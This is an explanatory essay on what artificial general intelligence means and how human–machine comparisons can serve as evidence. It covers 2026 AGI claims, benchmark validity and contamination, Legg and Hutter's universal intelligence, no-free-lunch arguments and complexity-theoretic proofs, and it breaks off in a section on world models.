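# What General Intelligence Requires, and What Comparing Humans with Machines Can Show

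## What general intelligence means and how a comparison can count as evidence

General intelligence is ability that extends across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, though authors differ on the exact conditions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with general intelligence, and most people who use the term measure it against human ability. The debate today is mostly about large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained to predict text and then usually trained further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. People who build these systems and people who study minds disagree about whether any of them is already AGI, and most of their evidence comes from comparing machines with people.

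In September 2026 two technology executives said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was here. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The following week the AGI Society, a research association, examined both claims. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes Brockman as adding "For me personally, I do think we're there", and points out that neither executive defined AGI or gave a test for it or a threshold of evidence.

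Both had hedged elsewhere. OpenAI as a company did not officially call Astra AGI (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*), and Brockman told reporters that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Huang had told investors in August that the industry had already achieved AGI "for many tasks", and in the same answer called such milestones "kind of senseless" (Duprey, 2026, *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*). The qualifier "for many tasks" is odd, because general intelligence is supposed to cover tasks nobody picked out in advance. Huang had also declared AGI achieved in March, based on the popularity of AI agents (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*).

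OpenAI's definition of AGI comes in two versions. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quotes the company's charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, gives the definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. A machine could meet only the charter's version if, for instance, it did most existing jobs well after heavy training on each but could not pick up a new one.

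### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can take over almost any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. In 2001 Shane Legg independently coined it as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel, published in 2007. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, recounts this history. The book's definition doesn't mention the brain and instead requires some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown to the system when it was built.

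The term caught on among researchers who thought their field had narrowed. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that they were reacting to projects such as Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of everyone with more limited goals.

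Its meaning then changed. In 1970 Marvin Minsky had expected a machine that could both read Shakespeare and "grease a car", but robots still struggled with doorknobs and laundry. Mitchell says the common definitions dropped physical tasks and came to cover only what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Meanwhile, people began to confuse generality with superiority. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, treats breadth and level of ability as separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate.

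### Three questions in one word

Arguments about AGI often conflate what general intelligence is, what a system needs in order to have it, and what would be evidence that a system has it. These are easier to tell apart in the case of literacy. Literacy is the ability to read and write. It does not require eyesight, since blind people can read Braille, though someone who had only met sighted readers might think it did. A child reading a page aloud is usually good enough evidence of literacy, but not if the child has memorised the page from hearing it. Memorisation undermines this evidence but does not change what literacy is or what it requires.

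The researchers Musser interviewed about current models disagree both about what general intelligence requires and about what the models can do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because people can make an open-ended range of requests to a model that has mastered it. This is mostly a view about what generality is. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet first. He and Agüera y Arcas could agree on every published test score and still disagree, because Bach has added a condition on how a system acquires its abilities. Goertzel reports that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and he finds no creative spark in it. His report is one user's evidence about an ability he considers necessary.

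*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that more evidence will not settle such disputes. Its example is the 2023 claim that an early frontier model showed "sparks" of AGI. By the paper's account, the parties largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether that counted as general intelligence. This describes only part of the dispute over language models. Mitchell objects that exams such as the SAT fail to distinguish a model that regurgitates its training data from one with flexible ability, and no definition of general intelligence would answer that objection.

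Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, rejects the question of what general intelligence is: "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." Different problems call for different abilities, and some abilities interfere with others. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. If Gopnik is right, comparing people with machines can still show which particular abilities a machine has, but there is no general ability to find.

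### What "human-level" can mean

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence, or thinking by comparable processes, from human-level intelligence, or thinking as well as people do. Burnell and colleagues ignore processes and consider only what a system can accomplish. Judging by accomplishment still doesn't settle which human or humans the machine has to equal.

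One reading requires the machine to match the best human expert at each task, such as the best mathematician at mathematics and the best translator at translation. No human has met this standard. Burnell and colleagues describe a similar case, a machine that scores at the 99th percentile of a human sample on all ten of the mental faculties they list, including memory, attention and reasoning. They add that no practical sample captures the full scope of human ability, so even that result would need further scrutiny.

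Another reading sets the standard for each task by the people who ordinarily do it, so the overall standard is a composite of many people. OpenAI's charter definition, which refers to most economically valuable work, fits this reading. Nurses do some of that work and accountants do some of the rest, but no nurse or accountant could do most of it. The standard for each job is lower than on the best-expert reading, but no individual human meets the composite standard.

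Averages can also produce composites. Suppose a machine has to beat the human median on each of ten abilities. The median scorer on memory and the median scorer on reasoning are usually different people. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would meet this standard. Human abilities do tend to go together, but if every pair correlated at 0.5, with normally distributed scores, the share would still be only one in eleven. Burnell and colleagues say that a machine above all ten medians matches the capabilities of at least half the sample, which is true of each ability taken separately. With those correlations, a machine exactly at the ten medians would equal or beat only about one person in eleven on all ten at once.

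On the remaining reading, a machine is at human level if its breadth and depth are comparable to those of one ordinary adult with no special talent. Nearly all adults meet this standard, but infants do not. A chess program fails for lack of breadth, while a machine that knows no surgery can pass, since most adults know none either. This is not simply the easiest standard, because an ordinary adult can find the way around an unfamiliar building or learn a new job over a few months, and a machine with expert exam scores might be unable to do either.

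The makeup of the human sample also shifts the line. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. They require this education because real-world tasks draw on schooling, but the requirement excludes many adults whose general intelligence nobody doubts. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from the variety of human abilities, cultures, schooling and tools that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point and amounts to a "sociological comparison". That is true of the phrase by itself, but researchers can choose a reference point by specifying the people, the tasks and the permitted tools.

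The machine's side of the comparison can also combine the achievements of several systems, and the total does not describe the abilities of any one of them. Within days of the September claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, as relayed by the AGI Society, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it.

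### How testers examine a language model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A program sends the model each task as text, often with instructions for formatting the answer. The model writes its reply one word or piece of a word at a time, usually with some randomness in the choice. The program then extracts the answer and scores it by comparing it with a key, running the code the model wrote, or passing the reply to a human or another model for grading. Because of the randomness, the same model can pass and fail the same item on different attempts, and Burnell and colleagues warn that results on long, multi-step tasks can vary wildly.

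For any task longer than a single question, a model needs a harness, which is software that gives it the task, keeps its notes or memory and carries out its actions. In a game, the harness describes the screen, reads the model's move, plays it and sends back the new screen. Scores can depend heavily on what the harness keeps from one step to the next. On one set of unfamiliar puzzle games, Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including the harness, because that is what people use and because developers often do not disclose the parts. They concede that this is like concluding a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

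Testers then compare the score with a human baseline, the result that people get on the same tasks. Burnell and colleagues want those people to work under the same conditions as the machine, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Published baselines may come from groups that are not comparable. Online workers given ten minutes per item and specialists given an afternoon and a library would produce very different human baselines on the same test.

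A score records performance, which is what a system does on a given test. Competence is the underlying ability the tester wants to learn about. A tourist can recite a memorised sentence of Hungarian without knowing the language, and a fluent speaker with laryngitis may struggle to say anything in it. Similarly, a model may produce a correct answer from memory, or may solve a problem but lose the mark because the scoring program could not find the answer in its reply.

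Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A test can have construct validity for people but not for machines. Mitchell argues that a machine with a given exam score may be unable to do what a person with that score could do. The bar exam works for people partly because of two facts that need not hold for an LLM: people can't memorise every past paper and commentary, and a candidate who can reason through a contract dispute on paper can usually also follow what a client is asking for.

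The best-known threat to validity is contamination, the presence of test items or close variants in a model's training data. Developers train LLMs on enormous amounts of public text, and many good benchmarks are public, so Burnell and colleagues recommend private test items and outside auditors. They also count earlier exposure to solution strategies as a problem, so deleting exact copies of the questions from the training data may not be enough.

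### How much a passed test is worth

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of a result if a claim is true, divided by the probability of the same result if the claim is false. Suppose 90% of systems with some ability pass a test, and 10% of systems without it also pass. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 90/10, or 9. If contamination lets 60% of the systems without the ability pass, the ratio falls to 90/60, or 1.5, even though the questions, the scoring rule and the score are unchanged.

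The odds after a test are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio. Someone who gave a system a 20% chance of having the ability (odds of 1 to 4) should move to 9 to 4, or about 69%, if it passes the clean test, but only to 1.5 to 4, or about 27%, if it passes the contaminated one.

Contamination weakens the evidence from a failure less than the evidence from a pass. On the clean test, 10% of systems with the ability fail and 90% of those without it fail, a ratio of one to nine. With contamination, 10% of those with the ability and 40% of those without it fail, a ratio of one to four. Failing a test whose answers were in the training data is therefore still fairly strong evidence that a system lacks the ability, provided the system had a fair chance to show it.

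The ratio also depends on the claim. A test of office tasks might strongly support the claim that a machine can do most paid office work, but give much weaker support to the claim that it can learn whatever an ordinary adult can. Astra's results cannot have a likelihood ratio for "AGI has arrived" until someone specifies what that claim means.

The percentages are harder to get for machines than for people. Examiners can follow candidates into their careers and see how many of those who passed turned out to lack the skill. With machines, researchers have no agreed group of generally intelligent systems to try a test on, and the leading models share too much training data to count as many independent cases. To estimate how often a system without the ability would pass, researchers therefore have to rely largely on identifying other ways it could pass, such as memorised items, shortcuts in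 the questions, or a harness that does part of the work. They then check whether the system used them.

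## Definitions and theorems that do not take humans as the standard

Every reading of "human-level" depends on a choice of people and tasks. Some researchers avoid that choice by defining intelligence for any system at all, so that a person, a crow and a program could all get a score on the same scale. Others use mathematics to argue that no system is generally intelligent, people included, or that nobody can feasibly train a machine to think as people do. Most of these arguments depend on how much weight each possible problem should get.

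### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who helped coin the term AGI, developed the best-known definition of this kind with Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from experts' informal definitions of human intelligence and condensed them into a "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then wrote this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

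Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, and Σ means that the terms are added up over all environments.

The agent, written π, is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next action based on everything that has happened so far. Legg and Hutter do not restrict how the agent works internally, so π could describe a chess program or a person pressing buttons.

An environment, μ, takes turns with the agent. It sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent sends back an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to learn from the rewards what to do. The sum covers only computable environments, those for which a program could calculate the probability of each observation and reward. Environments that use coins or dice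 qualify, because a program can calculate the odds.

V(μ,π) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the coin game pays 1/2 for a correct guess in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. With fair coins, exactly one coin lands heads half the time, so an agent that always guesses one has a V of 0.5, and an agent that always guesses zero has a V of 0.25. If the coins were heavily biased towards heads, an agent that kept count and changed its guess would beat both.

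K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed computer called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop. A trillion random digits almost certainly have high complexity, since there are far too few short programs to produce all the strings of that length.

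Finally, 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis that fits the data is preferable. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter infer that preferring the simpler pattern is part of what people mean by intelligence. They want agents with this preference to score better on average, so simple environments have to count for more.

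*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) places the informal definition among many that relate intelligence to performance in decision making, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. There is good reason to be wary of that appeal. People may well be right to prefer simple patterns in number puzzles, but that doesn't justify giving an environment more weight because its description is shorter. Someone who wanted to know how an agent would perform in hospitals and warehouses would weight situations by how often they occur there.

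The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. The chess machine Deep Blue scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A program that only keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation scores higher, since it can exploit some regularity in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, scores highest. It considers every computable environment consistent with its history, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

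Nobody knows where people would fall on this scale. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and they say that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

### How the reference machine can change the ranking

A small example shows how much depends on the reference machine. Suppose there were only three environments and two agents, A and B.

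| Environment | A's expected reward | B's expected reward | K (and weight) on machine 1 | K (and weight) on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1 (0.5) | 3 (0.125) |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 (0.25) | 1 (0.5) |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 (0.125) | 2 (0.25) |

On machine 1, A scores 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.575 and B scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5, so A is more intelligent. On machine 2, A scores 0.125 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.275 and B scores 0.05 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.65, so B is more intelligent. The agents and environments are the same in both cases, and only the lengths of the descriptions differ. Description lengths also differ between programming languages. A short program can describe a sorting task in a language with a built-in sorting command, while the same description might take a page in another language.

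A well-known theorem shows that changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, the length of the program that lets one machine simulate the other. This constant usually matters little when measuring complexity, since 100 bits is a tiny part of a million-bit description. But Υ has K in the exponent, so a 100-bit change in K can change a weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. In the toy case, the ranking reverses even though no K changes by more than 2 bits. Legg and Hutter conceded that the relative intelligence of agents could depend on the machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

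Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved how large the effect can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They take AIXI as defined for one reference machine and define an environment that gives no reward after AIXI's first action, but full reward forever after any other first action. They then construct a second reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. Scored with the second machine, the original AIXI gets almost 0, while an agent that starts with any other action gets almost 1. They also prove that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, scores almost as high as possible on some reference machine.

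These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say people should regard them as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of which machines are natural. One could require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program, but one would then have to justify the choice of standard machine. Markus Müller tried to assign each machine a probability based on how easily other machines can imitate it, but found that no stable set of probabilities exists.

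One agent would be more intelligent than another on every reference machine if it did at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that this never happens when the set includes all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently, some environment rewards the first agent's choice forever and never rewards the second's. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Universal intelligence therefore replaces the choice of a human sample with the choice of a reference machine, which is more precise but no easier to justify.

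### Attempts to make a usable test

Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody could calculate Υ, because no program can compute K for every input. Proving that a program is the shortest one that prints a given string requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of these may run for a very long time, and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever stop. The sum also has infinitely many terms.

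In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) set out to design a test for people, animals and machines. They proposed replacing Kolmogorov complexity (K) with a computable measure, such as Leonid Levin's, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. With base-2 logarithms, a 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps would score 30. A very slow program can't have the lowest score, so the search for the best program eventually ends.

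They also thought Υ gave far too much weight to trivial problems. They estimated that about 16 environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would carry around 95% of the weight, so a genius who was bad at simple things would score badly. Their own test begins with very simple environments and adjusts their complexity according to how the subject does. It adjusts the speed in the same way, to suit both slow and fast subjects. The tester can stop at any time, but a longer test gives a more accurate score.

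Hernández-Orallo had already built a simpler test from letter series, which he graded by difficulty using Levin's measure. An easy item is a, d, g, j, where the answer is m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which interleaves two series and has the answer g. People's scores on this test correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. But in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small program that did reasonably well on many IQ tests without being intelligent in any ordinary sense, which cast doubt on whether completing series is enough to show intelligence.

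The first trial of the newer approach compared people with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error how much reward each action tends to bring in each situation. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version of the test to the algorithm and to 20 people from a university department. In each of seven exercises, the player moved around a space of three to nine cells. Two characters moved around the same space in repeating patterns. Good left rewards behind it and Evil left penalties, and the player had to find out which was which. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, and the algorithm received the same information as data. A player moving at random could expect an average reward of zero.

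The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both tended to do worse when the patterns were more complex. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the people, because the researchers had chosen the algorithm's settings after trying 400 combinations on environments of this type. Even so, the researchers thought the test was not general enough, because they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, likewise judged that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly". They listed several possible reasons, including the low complexity of the patterns, the lack of noise and the absence of social behaviour.

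The researchers are very probably right to reject the prototype, but their reason is awkward. They had derived the test from the theory of computation so that it would not depend on human ability. When people scored about the same as a simple algorithm, they concluded that something was wrong with the test. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, people could really have only modest universal intelligence. Anyone who refuses to accept such a result is using human ability as a standard after all, at least for checking the test. This may be unavoidable. Early makers of thermometers also had to check their instruments against things they already knew to be hot or cold.

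### Adaptation, science and prediction

Υ does not account for how much computation an agent uses. Pei Wang, a computer scientist who has worked on general-purpose AI since the 1990s, includes scarcity in his definition of intelligence as the ability of an information-processing agent to adapt to its environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such an agent has finite processing power, has to respond in real time, and must be open to tasks that nobody prepared it for. A doctor alone on a night shift is in this position because there is no time to read everything relevant, and the next patient may have something the doctor has never seen.

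Wang's definition excludes AIXI, which needs unlimited computing power, and a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter would count either machine as intelligent if it did well enough across environments, and they consider Wang's requirement that resources be limited either unnecessary or wrong. It is unnecessary if all real systems have limited resources. And if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, they argue, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent because they had more resources than they needed. They add that a rat with human-level learning and problem solving would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

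Wang's definition concerns what a system does when it lacks the knowledge or time to work out the best answer. The rat is a good argument against measuring intelligence per gram of brain, but not against this definition. A real machine could hardly do well over the full range of environments without handling such situations, because it can't store an answer for everything. The two definitions therefore differ mostly over imaginary machines. They differ in practice when a test covers only a few kinds of task, since a system can then score well through preparation while adapting very little. François Chollet's definition, which is about how efficiently a system acquires new skills, is meant to deal with the same problem.

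In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), Michael Timothy Bennett also treats intelligence as adaptation and describes AGI as an "artificial scientist". A scientist has to decide what is worth investigating, find experiments that distinguish between explanations, and learn from a limited number of observations. Bennett has also objected to theories such as AIXI on grounds close to Leike and Hutter's. The objection is that a program does nothing until a machine interprets it, so we can't say how well it will perform without specifying the machine.

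How demanding the "artificial scientist" definition is depends on what counts as science. Most adults have never designed a laboratory experiment, but nearly all have tried to work out why a lamp won't turn on by changing the bulb and then trying another socket. If that counts as science, the definition requires roughly what an ordinary adult can do, but if only original research counts, it excludes most people.

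The most recent proposal, *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026), is explicitly for comparing people with AI. It uses philosopher Rudolf Carnap's four criteria for replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful for research, and simple. Similarity need not be perfect. The everyday concept of a fish once included whales, but zoologists excluded them to get a concept that was more useful to them. On exactness, Chen warns against words that mean different things for people and machines. For example, one can add memory to a computer, but not in the same sense to a person.

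Chen compares six definitions, including those based on IQ tests, reward and adaptation, and finds the one based on prediction the most promising. However, it does not adequately explain how predictions relate to behaviour and to benefits. For example, someone could predict a storm perfectly but not benefit from the prediction because they left the washing outside. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions, and calls this the Extended Predictive Hypothesis.

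Chen's definition is easier to apply than Υ, because researchers can ask a person and a machine to predict the same events. But they would still have to decide which events matter, since a weather model would do better than any person at predicting tomorrow's air pressure but worse than a toddler at predicting what will make the toddler's mother laugh. It is also unclear what would benefit a language model. If the benefit is whatever the tester decides to reward, the definition has the same weighting problem as Legg and Hutter's.

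### Whether anything is generally intelligent

Some people conclude from such problems that there is no general intelligence to measure. They often appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in the 1990s. In the version for learning, all methods do equally well on unseen cases when averaged uniformly over every possible problem.

Suppose a learner knows whether it rained on Monday and Tuesday and has to predict Wednesday. There are eight possible records of wet and dry for the three days. If all eight count equally, the rule "same as yesterday" is right in four of them, and so is "opposite of yesterday". Every other rule is also right in four, because each record of Monday and Tuesday can be followed by either a wet Wednesday or a dry one.

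*The Relativity of AGI* takes the theorem to show that there is no general learning apart from a particular distribution of tasks. It also denies that people are general in any formal sense. Human abilities are adapted to a narrow range of natural and cultural problems, and people routinely fail at large-scale arithmetic that machines do easily.

The theorem is correct, but the conclusion depends on counting all possible problems equally. In most places, weather tends to persist. If it stays the same from one day to the next 70% of the time, predicting "same as yesterday" is right 70% of the time and "opposite of yesterday" only 30%. Equal counting also means that a problem picked at random almost never has a substantial pattern to learn, because fewer than one in a thousand strings of any given length have a description more than ten bits shorter than themselves. Legg and Hutter had already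 answered the objection that the theorem makes universal intelligence impossible, replying that it does not apply because Υ does not weight environments uniformly.

The theorem therefore rules out a learner that beats guesswork on average over every conceivable world. Most people use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to handle many kinds of unfamiliar problems in a world with regularities, and the theorem does not rule that out.

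In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said that there was no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general only because people cannot imagine the problems they are unable to solve. He cited chess, among other things, as something people are bad at. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he held that the brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

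LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, and supported his position with a calculation. He treated the optic nerve as a million fibres, each either on or off. There are then 2^1,000,000 possible images, and a yes-or-no visual task assigns an answer to each, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. If the brain has 10^14 connections and each takes 32 bits to describe, it has at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) possible configurations. The share of the tasks that any of these configurations could perform is practically zero.

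The arithmetic is right, but any physical system would fail this test, including a computer the size of the Earth. Nearly all the tasks in the count are also arbitrary lists of answers with no rule behind them, so the calculation has the same weakness as the appeal to no free lunch. Hassabis's criterion, by contrast, is too easy to meet. A cheap laptop with unlimited memory could compute anything computable if someone supplied the right program, whereas an intelligent system can find a good method for itself in a reasonable time. LeCun made a related point in the same exchange, that a person with an endless supply of pens and paper could also compute anything but would be hopelessly inefficient at most problems.

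Alison Gopnik argues that there is no general intelligence because some abilities conflict, such as children's exploration and adults' planning. This is a better argument than one based on counting all possible problems, but a conflict between two abilities only limits how good a system can be at both. A system can still be fairly good at both or switch between them, as adults do when they wander around a new city and then settle on a route to work. How severe the conflicts are is an empirical question. Adults who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, which suggests that being good at one thing usually does not come at the expense of the rest. This does not settle whether people lose some abilities as they gain others while growing up.

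### Whether human-like cognition is too hard to learn

Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) accept in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that human cognition may be a form of computation, but argue that nobody can feasibly reproduce it by training a machine on data.

In one thought experiment, an engineer works under ideal conditions. She can draw error-free examples of situations and what people do in them, and she can use any learning method. Her task is to find a program, within a set length, whose behaviour in new situations is human-like more often than chance by a non-negligible margin.

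The proof supposes that the engineer has a method that always succeeds in feasible time, meaning time that does not grow explosively as the situations become more complex. She could then use it to decide, from sample inputs with yes-or-no answers, whether some short program predicts the answers perfectly or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss. Computer scientists have shown that a feasible method for this problem would also give feasible methods for thousands of others, and almost all computer scientists believe that those problems have none. If they are right, the engineer's method cannot exist.

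The assumption about those other problems is standard in computer science. The ideal conditions and the low bar strengthen the argument, since real engineers have worse data and higher ambitions. The argument fails at the premise that the engineer's problem is as hard as the one with yes-or-no answers. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) replies that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the distribution of situations and behaviours.

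To transfer the difficulty from one problem to the other, the proof has to let the engineer's data come from distributions that have nothing to do with people, including ones whose patterns are extremely hard to find. But she needs to succeed only on data from people, and a problem that is intractable in general can be easy in the cases that matter. For example, deciding whether three colours are enough for a map on which neighbouring countries must differ is intractable in general, but two colours are enough if the countries all lie in a row. Guerzhoy argues that a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the biases of each learning method, which may happen to suit human behaviour.

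Language models also make the conclusion hard to believe, since the proof requires only better-than-chance performance and they predict the next word of human writing far more often than chance. This is not a formal counterexample, because the theorem is about how the required effort grows, not any single success. But it is evidence that much human behaviour is not among the hard cases. The proof does show that no feasible learning method is guaranteed to work on all data, whatever produced it.

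### What *The Relativity of AGI* proves

*The Relativity of AGI* tries to prove limits on the concept of AGI. It defines AGI as a relation between an agent, a family of tasks, a distribution that gives the probability of each task, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as time and memory. The agent must satisfy nine axioms. The breadth axiom requires it to reach a certain level of performance on at least a fixed share of the tasks drawn from the distribution. Others require it to improve with experience, combine skills, use tools and judge its own chances of success.

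The paper's first theorem is that an agent can have AGI under one distribution and lack it under another. This follows almost immediately from including the distribution in the definition. The proof compares a distribution containing only a task the agent does well with one containing only a task it does badly, and neither tests breadth very well. A later theorem states that an agent's average score under the least favourable distribution equals its score on its worst task, because a critic who chooses the weights after seeing the results can put all the weight on that task. A claim that a machine is generally intelligent is therefore undefined until the person making it says which tasks count and how much.

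The paper also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy AGI, but its theorem does not support this. Suppose that breadth requires success on 90% of tasks, and that an agent succeeds on all the tasks in the original distribution. If a critic replaces 5% of them with a task the agent cannot do, the agent still succeeds on 95%. The critic has to replace more than 10%, and the theorem assumes a change larger than the permitted share of failures. An arbitrarily small change is enough only if the agent is already exactly at the threshold.

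The theorem against universal robustness contains a mistake. The robustness axiom allows a disturbance to harm performance on some share of tasks, say 5%. According to the theorem, an agent violates the axiom if a disturbance harms its performance on any positive share of tasks. But harm on 1% of tasks is within the 5% that the axiom allows, so the last step of the proof works only if the permitted share is zero.

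The most ambitious claim is that no procedure can correctly certify which agents have AGI, and that an agent therefore cannot certify itself. The paper infers that plans for self-improving AI that rely on such certification are ill-posed. The argument uses Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

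Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever, but the agents in the paper have fixed limits on time and memory. Such an agent can read only a limited amount of input, so an examiner could in principle run it on every input it has time to read. This would take far too long to be practical, but Rice's theorem does not rule it out.

Even for programs without such limits, the theorem rules out only a method that gives the right answer for every one. Programmers can still prove things about particular programs, and examiners can estimate an agent's success rate by testing it on a random sample of tasks. If the standard is success on 90% of tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 80% has less than a 1% chance of getting at least 90 right in a sample of 100.

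## Abilities said to be necessary for general intelligence

Testing a system on a sample of tasks shows how often it succeeds, but many researchers think general intelligence also requires particular abilities or features. They most often say that a system needs a model of how the world works, a body, goals it sets for itself, and the ability to retain what it learns from experience, recombine concepts systematically, and understand meaning.

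Saying that intelligence "needs" one of these abilities may mean that nothing could be intelligent without it, that people typically have it, or only that it is useful. For example, anything heavier than air needs lift to fly. Feathers are typical of birds, but aeroplanes fly without them, and a tailwind is merely useful. One generally intelligent being that lacks an ability is enough to show that the ability is not necessary.

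In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) use examples of this kind to reject several of the proposed conditions. Johnson, a writer at UC San Diego, describes the group as trying to separate what intelligence requires from what evolution happened to give people.

The best-known list of abilities that machines are said to lack comes from *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, a 2017 paper by Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman. They argued that machines should start with a basic grasp of physical objects and people's goals, as infants seem to. Machines should also explain events by their causes, build new concepts from old parts, use earlier learning to learn faster, and think quickly enough to act. As the title suggests, the list describes what makes human learning so good. It would take a further argument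 to show that a machine without an infant's grasp of physical objects could not be generally intelligent.

### A model of how the world works

In a debate on his website about GPT-3, a language model from 2020, the psychologist Steven Pinker agreed with two critics of such models, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, that enormous training sets at best compensate for the lack of a world model. The argument is roughly that a generally intelligent system needs a model of how the world works, including what causes what, because it has to cope with situations it has never encountered. To do so, it has to work out what would happen if it did one thing rather than another, and only such a model makes this possible.

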